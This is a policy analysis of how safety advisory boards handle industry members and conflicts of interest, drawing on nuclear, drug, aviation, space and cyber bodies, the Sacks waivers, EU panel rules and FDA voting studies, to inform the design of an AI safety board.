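On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft on its launch pad. NASA ran its own investigation, and Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to give the agency outside advice on safety. The law describes the panel's work in wording close to what Congress had used for the reactor committee ten years earlier. Both bodies were to review safety studies, advise on hazards and say whether safety standards were good enough.

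NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members to the panel. The law allows up to four to be NASA employees, but recent panels have consisted of outsiders, including retired military officers, former astronauts, engineers and safety specialists. Many have worked for aerospace companies. This is less of a problem than it would be on an FDA committee, because the panel mainly reviews NASA's conduct rather than companies' products. NASA's managers have the strongest reason to play down a danger, as the Challenger disaster showed, so it is most important that members be independent of NASA.

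But the panel's independence did not ensure that NASA followed its advice. In April 2002 its departing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been as worried about space shuttle safety as he was then. He was mainly concerned about ageing equipment and postponed improvements, and he did not predict the accident that destroyed Columbia ten months later. The accident investigators found that the panel had had little influence, and all nine members resigned in September 2003. Congress later required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA.

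The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes nearly the opposite approach when it wants help writing rules. It set up the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee in 1991, hoping to write rules faster if the people who had to follow them settled their differences first. The members are organisations, and each sends a representative. They include associations of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and airports, and unions of pilots and flight attendants. A group for the families of people killed in air crashes has also had a seat. The FAA gives the committee a task, and the committee forms a working group of specialists. The FAA then decides whether to turn the group's recommendations into a rule, on which the public can comment.

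Members of this aviation committee can openly represent their own groups' interests. An airline's representative explains what a rule would cost, and a pilots' union representative explains how it would affect pilots' work in the cockpit. Each can catch the other's exaggerations, but on some questions most members want the same answer.

TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank had ignited. They wanted airlines to inert the tanks, which means replacing much of the air above the fuel with a gas that does not support burning. The FAA asked its rulemaking committee to study the idea, and in 1998 a working group reported that inerting was impractical. In 2001 a second group found no design whose benefits would justify its cost.

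The FAA's own engineers kept working on the problem, and their tests showed that a tank could contain about 12% oxygen without exploding. This was more than designers had usually allowed, so a smaller and simpler system would be enough. The FAA announced the new design in 2002 and in 2008 issued a rule requiring airlines to make their tanks less flammable. The industry groups may well have been sincere, since they based their cost estimates on the heavier systems that engineers knew about at the time. But their members would have had to pay for the equipment and had little reason to look for a cheaper version. Because the FAA had its own laboratory and engineers, it could ask the industry about cost without having to accept its estimates.

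### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious cyber incidents and recommended improvements, is the closest precedent for an AI safety board. It dealt with fast-changing software, much of the evidence belonged to a few large companies, and several of its members worked for similar companies. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

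Biden's order required the board to include both federal officials and people from the private sector. The secretary of homeland security chose the private members, and either the chair or the deputy chair had to be one of them. The first board's 15 members included officials from bodies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI, and security executives from Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. These executives were much closer to the technical work than the chief executives on PCAST are. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, had worked on security at Google for two decades. The Department of Homeland Security exempted the board from the law on federal advisory committees, so it did not have to meet in public or balance its members' points of view.

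The board's hardest case concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key Microsoft used to confirm users' identities. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

Adkins, a Google executive, recused herself from the review because Google competes with Microsoft in email, office software and cloud computing. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who no longer worked there, replaced her as acting deputy chair. To learn how other companies protected such keys, the board collected evidence from Microsoft's main competitors, including Google, so it could still use Google's knowledge without a Google executive taking part in the judgement.

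The board's report, released in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, had made a series of avoidable mistakes, and needed to overhaul its security culture. The report is good evidence that a board with industry members can criticise a powerful company, but no Microsoft employee took part, so it is not evidence that executives will criticise their own companies. Google soon cited the report to sell its own office software, so the review would have been much easier to attack if Adkins had signed it.

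Recusing members from reviews of their employers also does not address conflicts of interest in choosing what a board reviews. Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which the hackers also exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The board began instead with a flaw in Log4j, free software that no large company owned, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. Microsoft had an employee on the first board, but officials said that the department and the White House had chosen the subject, and nobody has shown that Microsoft influenced them.

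Critics wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board to look more like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates plane crashes and that partly inspired it. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that part-time members with jobs at technology companies had unavoidable conflicts of interest, and she argued for full-time, independent investigators. The Department of Homeland Security wanted Congress to make the board permanent and let it demand evidence, because the board relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A technology trade association warned at the same hearing that forcing companies to provide evidence could make them less willing to share information.

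The NTSB also makes extensive use of company engineers. After a crash, it lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions join the investigation as parties, and each provides people who know the aircraft. They help gather the facts, but the NTSB's staff do the final analysis, and its five full-time government members decide on the probable cause. The companies may submit their own theories in writing. This arrangement gives investigators access to the engineers' knowledge without giving the manufacturer a vote on the cause, although an engineer who helps collect the facts can still affect which ones the investigators see.

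### How the task affects industry's role

| Body | Task | Who picks the members | Role of company employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS | Judge reactor designs and safety standards | The NRC, after an open call | Can be members, but must withdraw if they have a conflict |
| FDA committees | Judge evidence on drugs and devices | The FDA, though industry chooses its own representative | One seat without a vote, which the FDA has tried to restrict |
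| EMA medicines committee | Judge whether to recommend a medicine | EU countries, for most seats | None |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Review NASA's safety | NASA's administrator | Can be members, subject to ethics rules |
| Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee | Help to write workable rules | The FAA, from organisations with a stake | Full members who speak for their organisations |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Find out why a cyber incident happened | The secretary of homeland security | Full members who withdrew case by case |

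Bodies that judge a particular product or incident tend to keep interested companies out of the decision. The EMA does this most strictly and the Cyber Safety Review Board did it least, but even that board removed its deputy chair from the Microsoft review. The one body that exists to draft rules openly includes industry members. This difference makes sense because a verdict on a reactor or a drug can make or ruin one company, whose executives will predictably want a favorable one. A rule applies to many companies, which may want different things, and is useless if nobody can follow it.

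The evidence for this pattern is thin, because it comes from a handful of bodies, only one of which mainly drafts rules. The fuel-tank case also shows how easily the two tasks overlap. The answer to whether inerting was practical decided whether passengers would get the protection, even though the question sounded like one about drafting a rule. An AI board might likewise hear that a safety test is "unworkable", and would need someone who could check that claim.

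These bodies also tend to restrict advisers' interests in companies rather than industry experience itself. The ACRS recruits people who have spent decades in the nuclear industry, and the EMA lets most former company employees serve after three years. The EU's panel on AI also distinguishes between current and former employees, while PCAST does not.

### Where AI differs

Nuclear power has many experienced people who do not work for the company under review. They have worked at other utilities, in national laboratories, at universities or in the navy, which runs its own reactors. The FDA can choose from thousands of doctors who have treated patients with the disease in question. Far fewer people have tested the most advanced AI models before their release, and most of them work for the developers or depend on the developers for access. The EU found 60 people for its panel, but several governments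 are now trying to recruit from the same small group.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster. An engineer who left a reactor manufacturer in 2023 still understands most of the reactors running today. Someone who left an AI developer that year has never worked inside a company on models like today's. If an AI board copied the EMA's three-year wait, it would exclude many of the people who know current models best. The board could shorten the wait for engineers who sell their shares, or apply it only to matters involving their former employer.

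Reactor and drug companies need the government's permission to sell their products, so they have to hand over their evidence. The ACRS can do without members from NuScale because NuScale must submit its safety case to the NRC and answer questions about it. In the United States, an AI developer can release a model without a licence, so a board with no members from AI developers might not see their evidence unless officials found another way to get it.

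These reviews would also be too slow for AI models. The ACRS took an average of two and a half months to report after the NRC's staff finished the advanced version of their safety evaluation for a combined licence. Google released four AI models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. An AI board could not review each model this way, but it could review a developer's tests and the rules the developer follows when a model fails them, since these tests and rules change less often.

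The most useful ACRS practice for an AI board to copy is probably its handling of members with conflicts of interest. A company engineer could explain a test and correct the board's mistakes, then leave before the board decided what to recommend. But recusal works for the ACRS because each member has a conflict in only a few cases. There are so few leading AI developers that an engineer from one of them would have a conflict in nearly every important discussion, since the board would be judging either the engineer's employer or its rivals. A non-voting seat would reflect that engineer's role more honestly than full membership with recusal from most discussions.

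## Conflict-of-interest rules and how they apply to candidates

A government can give a non-voting seat to a company engineer whose employer's interests come up in nearly every discussion. Whether it needs that compromise depends on its conflict-of-interest rules. American rules depend mainly on what a member owns, and EU rules mainly on the member's employer. An engineer who worked for an AI developer but owned no shares in it could help an American board write safety rules for the whole industry, but could not join the EU's scientific panel.

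### Balance on American boards

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's viewpoints to be fairly balanced, and what counts as balanced depends on the committee's task. An anti-hunger group sued over a committee under President Reagan that consisted almost entirely of corporate executives, because nobody on it spoke for people who relied on food programmes. In 1983 a federal appeals court let Reagan keep the committee, because its job was to apply business methods to government costs and the court thought executives were a reasonable choice for that.

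In 2020 a federal judge ruled against a commission on policing set up under President Trump, because all its members came from law enforcement. He allowed the commission to publish its report only with a notice that the government had broken the law.

A membership that is lawful for one task could therefore be unlawful for another. PCAST's membership became harder to defend as balanced once the council took on the report on AI risk. The outcome of a lawsuit would still be uncertain, because judges have disagreed about whether courts can decide what balance means.

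An agency that chooses to set up a committee must submit a plan for balancing its membership, as the Congressional Research Service notes. PCAST does not appear to need such a plan, because the president created the council.

### What a special government employee may not do

The balance requirement does not cover members' financial interests. For special government employees, section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208) makes it a crime to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that would affect those interests. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law applies even if the board only makes recommendations. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful offence.

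The interests of a member's spouse, children under 18, business partner and employer count as the member's own, as do those of any company with which the member is negotiating for a job. The interests of parents and adult children do not count.

Most special government employees on advisory committees start by filing a confidential form that lists their investments, jobs and other outside positions. The form does not require them to state what each investment is worth, so an ethics official who needs to know has to ask.

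The official then has to decide what kind of matter the board is discussing, because the Office of Government Ethics exempts small holdings of listed shares up to a limit that depends on the matter. The long-standing limits include shares owned by a spouse or minor children.

| What the board is discussing | Example | Listed shares a member can hold and still take part |
|---|---|---|
| Broad policy that affects many different groups | Whether to spend more on AI research | Any amount, because section 208 does not apply |
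| A rule for one industry | Whether AI developers must let outsiders test their models | Up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them |
| A decision about a particular company | Whether an agency should stop using one developer's model | Up to $15,000 |

A report on AI risk could include all three kinds. Officials might call the whole report broad policy to remove the conflict, but that would be hard to justify for a recommendation about the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies can build them.

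Diversified investment funds are exempt in any amount. Shares in a private company do not qualify for the small-holding exemption, whatever their value. This rule affects many potential members of an AI board because they hold equity in start-ups.

Another exemption lets a special government employee on an advisory committee help write a rule for an entire industry even if the rule would affect their employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one company among many. In the regulation's example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help a committee recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials.

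This exemption covers the member's job but not shares in the employer. An AI engineer who earns $500,000 a year could therefore advise on a testing rule, but not if she also owned $30,000 of her employer's shares. Treating shares more strictly has some logic even though the salary is far larger, because a new rule could move the share price overnight but would rarely change an engineer's salary. But AI developers pay many of their engineers partly in shares, so the exemption will help fewer of them than it helps chemists.

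Selling the shares would solve the problem but could mean a large tax bill. Full-time officials who sell investments to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, while special government employees cannot. An engineer who received her shares when they were nearly worthless and sold them for $1 million to join an unpaid board could owe up to $238,000 in federal tax.

A separate ethics regulation covers loyalties that section 208 does not. Members should stay out of a matter involving a company if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, for example because they worked there within the past year, unless the agency allows them to take part.

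A member who has a conflict under section 208, and no exemption, must recuse or get a waiver.

### Two kinds of waiver

Section 208 allows the official who appoints a member to waive a conflict on either of two grounds.

To grant a waiver under section 208(b)(1), the official must decide that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. Under section 208(b)(3), which applies only to members of federal advisory committees, the official must certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. A chief executive who owns $5 billion of shares in an AI developer could therefore get a waiver under section 208(b)(3), but could hardly get one under section 208(b)(1) because the interest is so large.

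In both cases the member must disclose the interest beforehand and the official must put the decision in writing. Officials should consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but they do not need its consent. Members of the public can ask for a copy of a waiver, with some details removed. The Food and Drug Administration must also post its waivers online at least 15 days before a committee meets. An AI board could easily do the same, which would let critics object before the board gives its advice.

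### The waivers for David Sacks

The best-known waivers in AI policy went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who is now one of PCAST's two chairs. From the start of Trump's second term, he was the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, serving as an unpaid special government employee. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Senator Warren's office (2025) points out that special government employees, unlike regular ones, may accept pay from private companies for the time they spend working for the government. The rules are looser for them because their work is temporary.

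One argument for letting Sacks do both jobs was that an adviser who left the industry altogether would gradually lose touch with it. Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington guiding policy and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". But he also did not want to give up his interest in Craft or go through Senate confirmation, according to news reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

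The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March 2025. His reasoning began with what Sacks had sold. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. Before Sacks took the job, he and Craft had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and he had held shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood.

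Sacks still had stakes in private crypto companies, which are harder to sell. Warrington acknowledged that Sacks's government work could change the value of his own investments. But according to Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter, the private stakes were less than 3.8% of Sacks's total investment assets, so Warrington concluded that they were too small to be likely to compromise his work, which is the test in section 208(b)(1). Warrington waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability" to the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore work on rules for the whole industry, but the quoted wording does not cover decisions about a single company.

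Sacks received a second waiver, for AI, the same month. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reports that both waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial". Judging by Axios (2025), the White House did not post its memo on his AI holdings until 13 June, so the public could not read it for more than two months. Sacks gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

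Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis. The number of investments is not much evidence for this, because a venture capital firm normally owns small pieces of many companies. The use of a percentage is a better reason to criticize the waivers. If Sacks's investments were worth $500 million, 3.8% would be $19 million, which would give anyone a reason to care about crypto policy.

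The percentage is also hard to compare with the exemptions, which are in dollars. A professor with $500,000 in savings, including $30,000 in one AI company, would be over the limit for advising on a rule for AI developers. The shares would be 6% of her savings, so she would also look more conflicted than Sacks by the measure used in his waiver. Warrington's use of a percentage has some merit, because a rich person probably cares less than a poor one about the same sum, and a test based only on dollars would exclude almost everyone who has succeeded in business. He could have met both concerns by publishing the percentage and the dollar value together.

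Nobody outside the government could check the 3.8%. Warren complained that Sacks's financial disclosure was not public, and she asked the Office of Government Ethics what his investments were worth in total and whether it had supported the waiver. Warrington wrote that the White House had consulted the office but that the decision was the White House's to make. The law does work this way, so the people who wanted Sacks's services also judged whether his interests should prevent him from providing them, a month after Trump had fired the head of the ethics office.

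Sacks left the special adviser post in March 2026 after reaching the 130-day limit for special government employees, but remained co-chair of PCAST, according to *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role* (McDonald, 2026). Because PCAST is an advisory committee, if he needs a waiver for his work there, the White House can now use the easier test of whether it needs him.

### Representatives and the 2004 audit

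Federal ethics law does not bind representative members, so an agency that wants to appoint an expert with a conflict of interest can easily avoid the law by calling the expert a representative.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2004 that some agencies appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted independent advice on the government's behalf (GAO-04-328). Some members were supposed to represent a field of expertise. A toxicologist, for example, might have been appointed to represent toxicology, although the field has no collective position to represent. Agencies did not review these members for conflicts of interest, even though the public could easily have taken them for independent experts.

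GAO partly blamed unclear guidance, which the Office of Government Ethics clarified in 2004 and 2005. A representative must speak for a recognisable group with a stake in the subject, and expertise alone does not make someone a representative. Agencies should not give members representative status to avoid the ethics rules. The General Services Administration, which oversees the committee system, also began recording each member's status in a public database.

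These changes were useful, but they left the choice to the same agencies. GAO told Congress in 2008 that some agencies still seemed to be using representative appointments wrongly. The House has several times passed bills to tighten the law, but none has been enacted.

### The status of PCAST's members

Whether the executives on PCAST are special government employees ought to be a simple question. No public document appears to answer it.

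Trump's order creating the council, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government". That could describe either status or a mixture. President Obama's 2010 order for his own council used almost the same words, so the wording is probably boilerplate and not a decision about members' legal status. Trump's order also says that members serve without pay, but this does not settle their status, because special government employees can be unpaid.

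The guidance that followed the GAO report suggests the council's members should be special government employees. The White House presented them as individual luminaries and did not ask companies or trade associations to nominate anyone. John Martinis, the physicist, also has no obvious group to represent. The members' status should eventually appear in the public database, but readers of the council's report on AI risk will need to know it by February.

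If PCAST's members are special government employees, several of them have conflicts that no exemption covers. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, puts Sergey Brin's net worth at $264.3 billion and Jensen Huang's at $187.1 billion. Most of that presumably consists of shares in the companies they founded. Warrington's reasoning about Sacks would not apply to them, because an interest that makes up most of someone's wealth is substantial. They would need to recuse themselves from recommendations about AI developers or chip makers, or the White House would have to certify that it needs them despite the conflict.

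If the council's members are representatives, these conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to them, and readers should treat the council's report as the industry's view. The White House could clarify the members' status in one sentence when it publishes the report.

### Employment, contracts and declarations in the EU

Article 10 of the EU's implementing regulation prohibits members of the scientific panel from being employees of an AI developer, or in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The prohibition lasts for the whole two-year term.

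Anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with an AI developer, and the last phrase allows the Commission to ignore it. But the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) left the phrase out. It barred candidates from having any contractual relationship with a developer, either when they applied or during their term. A cautious candidate who read only the call might have decided not to apply because of a contract that the regulation would have allowed.

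The bar also covers more organisations than the phrase "AI developer" suggests. It applies to providers of AI systems as well as providers of general-purpose models, and under the AI Act an organisation can become a provider by building an AI system and using it under its own name. A university hospital that builds a tool to read its own scans could therefore count as a provider, and a strict reading of the rule might exclude that university's professors. The Commission evidently does not read the rule that strictly, since most of the panel's members are academics.

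Owning shares does not trigger the bar. Candidates have to declare any current investment of more than €10,000 in an organisation with an interest in the panel's field, or one that carries at least 5% of the votes. They also have to declare their relevant activities over the past five years, including:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts
- membership of boards that make decisions
- research support, whether it went to them or to the institution they belong to
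- expert testimony, and any position in which they defended an opinion on the subject

US financial rules don't cover what a member has argued in public, but the EU's form requires candidates to declare it because it might compromise their independence. This applies to longtime campaigners and lobbyists, whether they have warned about AI or played down the danger. Candidates must also declare patents that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children of any age.

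The Commission decides whether a candidate's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting certain opinions or voting on certain items. The guidance does not include a waiver. An official who thinks the panel badly needs a candidate can interpret "conflict" narrowly, but cannot find a conflict and then overlook it.

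Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission also considers conflicts after appointment, when it chooses members for particular tasks. If it hires a member to evaluate a developer's model, it must check whether that work would compromise the member's other tasks for the panel and, if so, give those tasks to someone else. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change.

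Breaking these rules can lead to dismissal but is not a crime in itself, unlike a breach of section 208. The threat of dismissal is more credible than on most boards because the Commission can quickly fill the seat from its reserve list of qualified candidates. Panel members' declarations are public, although the Commission tells search engines not to list them. A PCAST member's declaration would be confidential if it was filed on the usual form.

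The panel has its own regulation, but the Commission has used a similar distinction in its other expert groups since 2016. It sorts their members into five types:

| Type | Who the members are |
|---|---|
| A | Individuals who give their own independent view |
| B | Individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share |
| C | Organisations, such as companies, trade unions and charities |
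| D | Authorities of EU countries |
| E | Other public bodies |

Type A members file a declaration of interests like the panel's. Lobbying organisations in type C, and those behind type B members, must join the EU's Transparency Register and publish information such as their lobbying budgets. American representatives have no equivalent duty as committee members. The Commission can still put someone in the wrong category, as American agencies did, but a company employee who sits as type A must list the job on a public form.

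### The UK's code of practice

The UK relies more on committee members' judgement. Its *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, which the Government Office for Science last revised in 2021, is guidance, not law. Members are expected to declare their interests, the committee's secretariat keeps a public register of them, and each committee sets its own rules for handling conflicts.

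Some British committees distinguish between types of interest in a way that would be useful to an AI board. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises on chemicals in food and elsewhere, separates personal interests, such as shares and consulting fees, from non-personal ones, such as a company grant to a member's department. It also asks whether an interest concerns the product under discussion. A member who owns shares in the product's maker would normally take no part in the decision, while one whose department once had a grant from the maker might only have to declare it. How the rules are applied depends heavily on the chair, who may be reluctant to exclude a distinguished colleague from a discussion.

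### Three candidates under each set of rules

Suppose a government is filling seats on an AI safety board that will discuss two proposals. One would require every developer of advanced AI models to let outsiders test the models before release. The other would have the government stop using the models of one developer, a listed company called Northgate.

The government is considering three people, all invented:

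- A chief executive runs Northgate and owns $40 million of its shares.
- A professor studies how AI models fail. Northgate gave her university $600,000 for her laboratory, and she owns 4% of a private start-up that sells AI tools to hospitals. Her stake is worth about $200,000.
- A tester works for a nonprofit that examines AI models for dangerous abilities. The nonprofit has an agreement with Northgate that gives it early access to models. He owns no shares.

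| Candidate | US special government employee, on the testing rule | US special government employee, on Northgate | US representative | EU panel member | UK committee member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Must recuse or get a waiver | Must recuse or get a waiver | Passes | Barred | Declares, and probably takes no part in decisions |
| Professor | Passes | Probably has to recuse | Has no group to represent | Passes if she has no relevant contract of her own, perhaps with restrictions | Declares, and probably takes part in the testing rule |
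| Tester | Probably passes | Probably has to recuse | Passes if he speaks for the nonprofit | Passes if he has no relevant contract of his own, perhaps with restrictions | Declares, and the chair decides |

If the chief executive sold all her shares but kept her job, she could advise an American board on the testing rule as a special government employee. The exemption for employers would then cover her, as long as her pay did not depend on the share price and the rule did not single out Northgate. She would still have to recuse herself from the decision on Northgate, and the EU would still bar her because of her job. If she retired and kept the shares, the EU could consider her application, although the Commission would probably regard the $40 million holding as a conflict. In the United States she would still need a waiver because of the shares.

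The professor is harder to classify. Under American law, the grant belongs to her university, and a rule for the whole industry would have only a remote effect on it. But if the board were deciding about Northgate alone, a reasonable person might well doubt her impartiality, because the company pays for her laboratory. Her start-up's work is too far from advanced models to create a conflict on either proposal. If the board took up AI in hospitals, though, she would have to recuse herself or get a waiver, since her shares are private and no small-holding exemption applies.

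Under the EU rules, her eligibility depends on what contracts she has signed. Universities usually sign grant agreements themselves, so she may have no contract with Northgate. But her start-up sells AI systems, so it is a provider. If she also advises it under a consulting contract, she would probably have to end that contract before joining. She could keep the shares and declare them. A professor who gives up a small consulting fee but keeps a $200,000 stake has complied with the bar while keeping most of her financial interest in the company, so the Commission has to address the remaining conflict when it reviews her declaration.

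The tester's case also depends on contracts. The access agreement is between his nonprofit and Northgate, but developers often require individual testers to sign confidentiality agreements too. If he has signed one, he has a contract with a provider. Under the regulation, the Commission would have to decide whether that contract could affect his independence, but the wording of the call would rule him out. Some of the panel's actual members test unreleased models in their jobs, so the Commission seems to have found a way to accept them.

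His largest conflict may come from the testing rule rather than from Northgate, because requiring every developer to get outside tests would give nonprofits like his far more work and bargaining power. An American ethics official would probably still let him advise on the rule under an exemption, because his interest comes from his job and the rule would affect all testing organisations in the same way. But if only two or three organisations could do the tests, the official might decide that the effect on his employer was too distinctive for the exemption to apply.

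The chief executive can avoid these calculations if the American agency appoints her as Northgate's representative. The agency would then not have to review her finances, even though she would have the most money at stake of the three. The professor could not use that route because nobody has asked her to represent them, so she would have to declare her grant and her start-up shares before joining the board.

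## Whether financial interests change the advice given

Conflict-of-interest rules are worth the trouble only if interests change what members advise. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI advisory board by comparing members' votes with their finances. Few such boards exist, and none seems to have published its members' individual votes. The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members vote in public on yes-or-no questions after an official reads out their conflicts of interest.

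### How FDA advisers voted

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the records of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest, and at 22%, more than half of the committee's members had one. Committee members were recused on only 22 occasions, about 1% of the total.

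These conflicts were only weakly linked to the votes. At the 76 meetings about particular drugs where Lurie and colleagues could analyse votes, committees with more conflicted members were no more likely to support the drug. Individual members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for it than colleagues at the same meeting without one (for example, about 55 in 100 rather than 50 in 100). The paper overstates this result by describing it as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, when the calculation compares individual votes.

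The effect came from members with ties to competitors of the drug's maker. This is odd, because one might expect someone who owns shares in a rival company to vote against the drug. These members cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 30 expected from their colleagues' votes. Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings on which to test ties to the maker itself, and they suggest that the FDA may have screened out the more serious of those ties. They also suggest that members with a tie to any drug company may be sympathetic to the industry in general. If so, making members sell their shares would do little to change their votes.

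They then recalculated the votes without the conflicted members. This made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it did not reverse the outcome for any drug. The 31 meetings are poor evidence of bias, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour. If ten members vote yes and three of them have financial ties, removing the three cuts the margin from ten to seven even though they voted like everyone else.

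Members with conflicts of interest did change the result of one meeting outside the main sample, a 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The FDA had one of them, Bextra, withdrawn within two months anyway. A meeting that made the newspapers is a poor guide to typical meetings, but this one shows that a few votes can change the result when a committee is divided.

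A later study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker tended to vote in the maker's favour, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not. The tendency was far stronger among members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone.

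The table converts both studies' results to a common scale. It assumes a vote on which members without the tie would split evenly.

| Study | Member's tie | Yes votes per 100 members with the tie, against 50 without | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | To the drug's maker | 37 | No |
| Lurie and colleagues | To a competitor | 60 | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | To either | 55 | Yes |
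| Pham-Kanter | To the maker only | 60 | Yes |
| Pham-Kanter | To the maker and competitors | 54 | No |
| Pham-Kanter | Seat on an advisory board for the maker only | 83 | Yes |

Some of the gap in the last figure probably existed before the companies paid anyone, because they choose whom to invite onto their advisory boards and have every reason to pick doctors who already think well of the drug. Kanter (as she now signs her work) said at a conference covered by AJMC, a medical publication, that conflicts can matter a great deal but that it is necessary to look at the nature of the tie.

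Other researchers have found even less of an effect. In Cooper and Golec (2019), *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than money did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. Most financial ties probably have a small effect, but a close tie to a single company may have a large one.

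The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Part of the reason is that companies help to choose the speakers. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's maker had flown a speaker in. At 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023, 43% of public speakers reported a conflict, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. The FDA encourages these speakers to declare their interests but does not require it. An AI board could keep companies out of the vote by hearing them as witnesses instead of giving them seats, but it should require every witness to disclose who paid for their travel.

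### Rival executives with a shared interest

Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among drug committee members with ties to several competitors, but that finding may not apply to a board of competing executives. A drug committee usually votes on one company's product. Approval helps the maker and may hurt its rivals, so a doctor who consults for all of them has a financial interest on both sides. A safety rule for a whole industry imposes costs on every company in it, so executives from competing companies may share an interest in opposing it.

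Suppose a professor consults for three AI developers. Her interests partly cancel out when the board is deciding whether a government agency should stop using one developer's model. But if the board is deciding whether every developer must admit outside testers, all three clients would probably prefer a lighter rule, so her interests reinforce each other. Executives on such a board are in a worse position, since each is tied to one company and all of them may want the same answer. The model of biased advice also implies that a second adviser with a bias in the same direction adds little.

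Executives from rival companies do not always want the same rules. If the United States restricts exports of AI chips, a chip maker loses sales, while an American developer may benefit because its foreign competitors have fewer chips. Executives from the two companies would be useful checks on each other's advice about export rules. A large developer might also welcome an expensive testing rule that a start-up could not afford. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. If that is right, executives are more likely to share an interest in light rules. A government should therefore work out which members' companies would gain or lose for each subject on the board's agenda. If they would all lose from a rule, the number of executives who oppose it is weak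 evidence against it.

None of the voting studies shows how much financial interests would bias a chief executive's advice. FDA committees' voting members are mostly doctors and researchers, and only 19% of the consulting arrangements Lurie and colleagues recorded were worth more than $10,000. A founder with billions of dollars in shares has far more at stake, but nobody has measured whether bias grows in proportion to the money involved. The FDA also gives its committees trial data and its own scientists' analysis, which limits how far a member can stray from the evidence. An AI board may have to rely on its members for the facts, so a biased member could do more damage.

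### Payments after the vote

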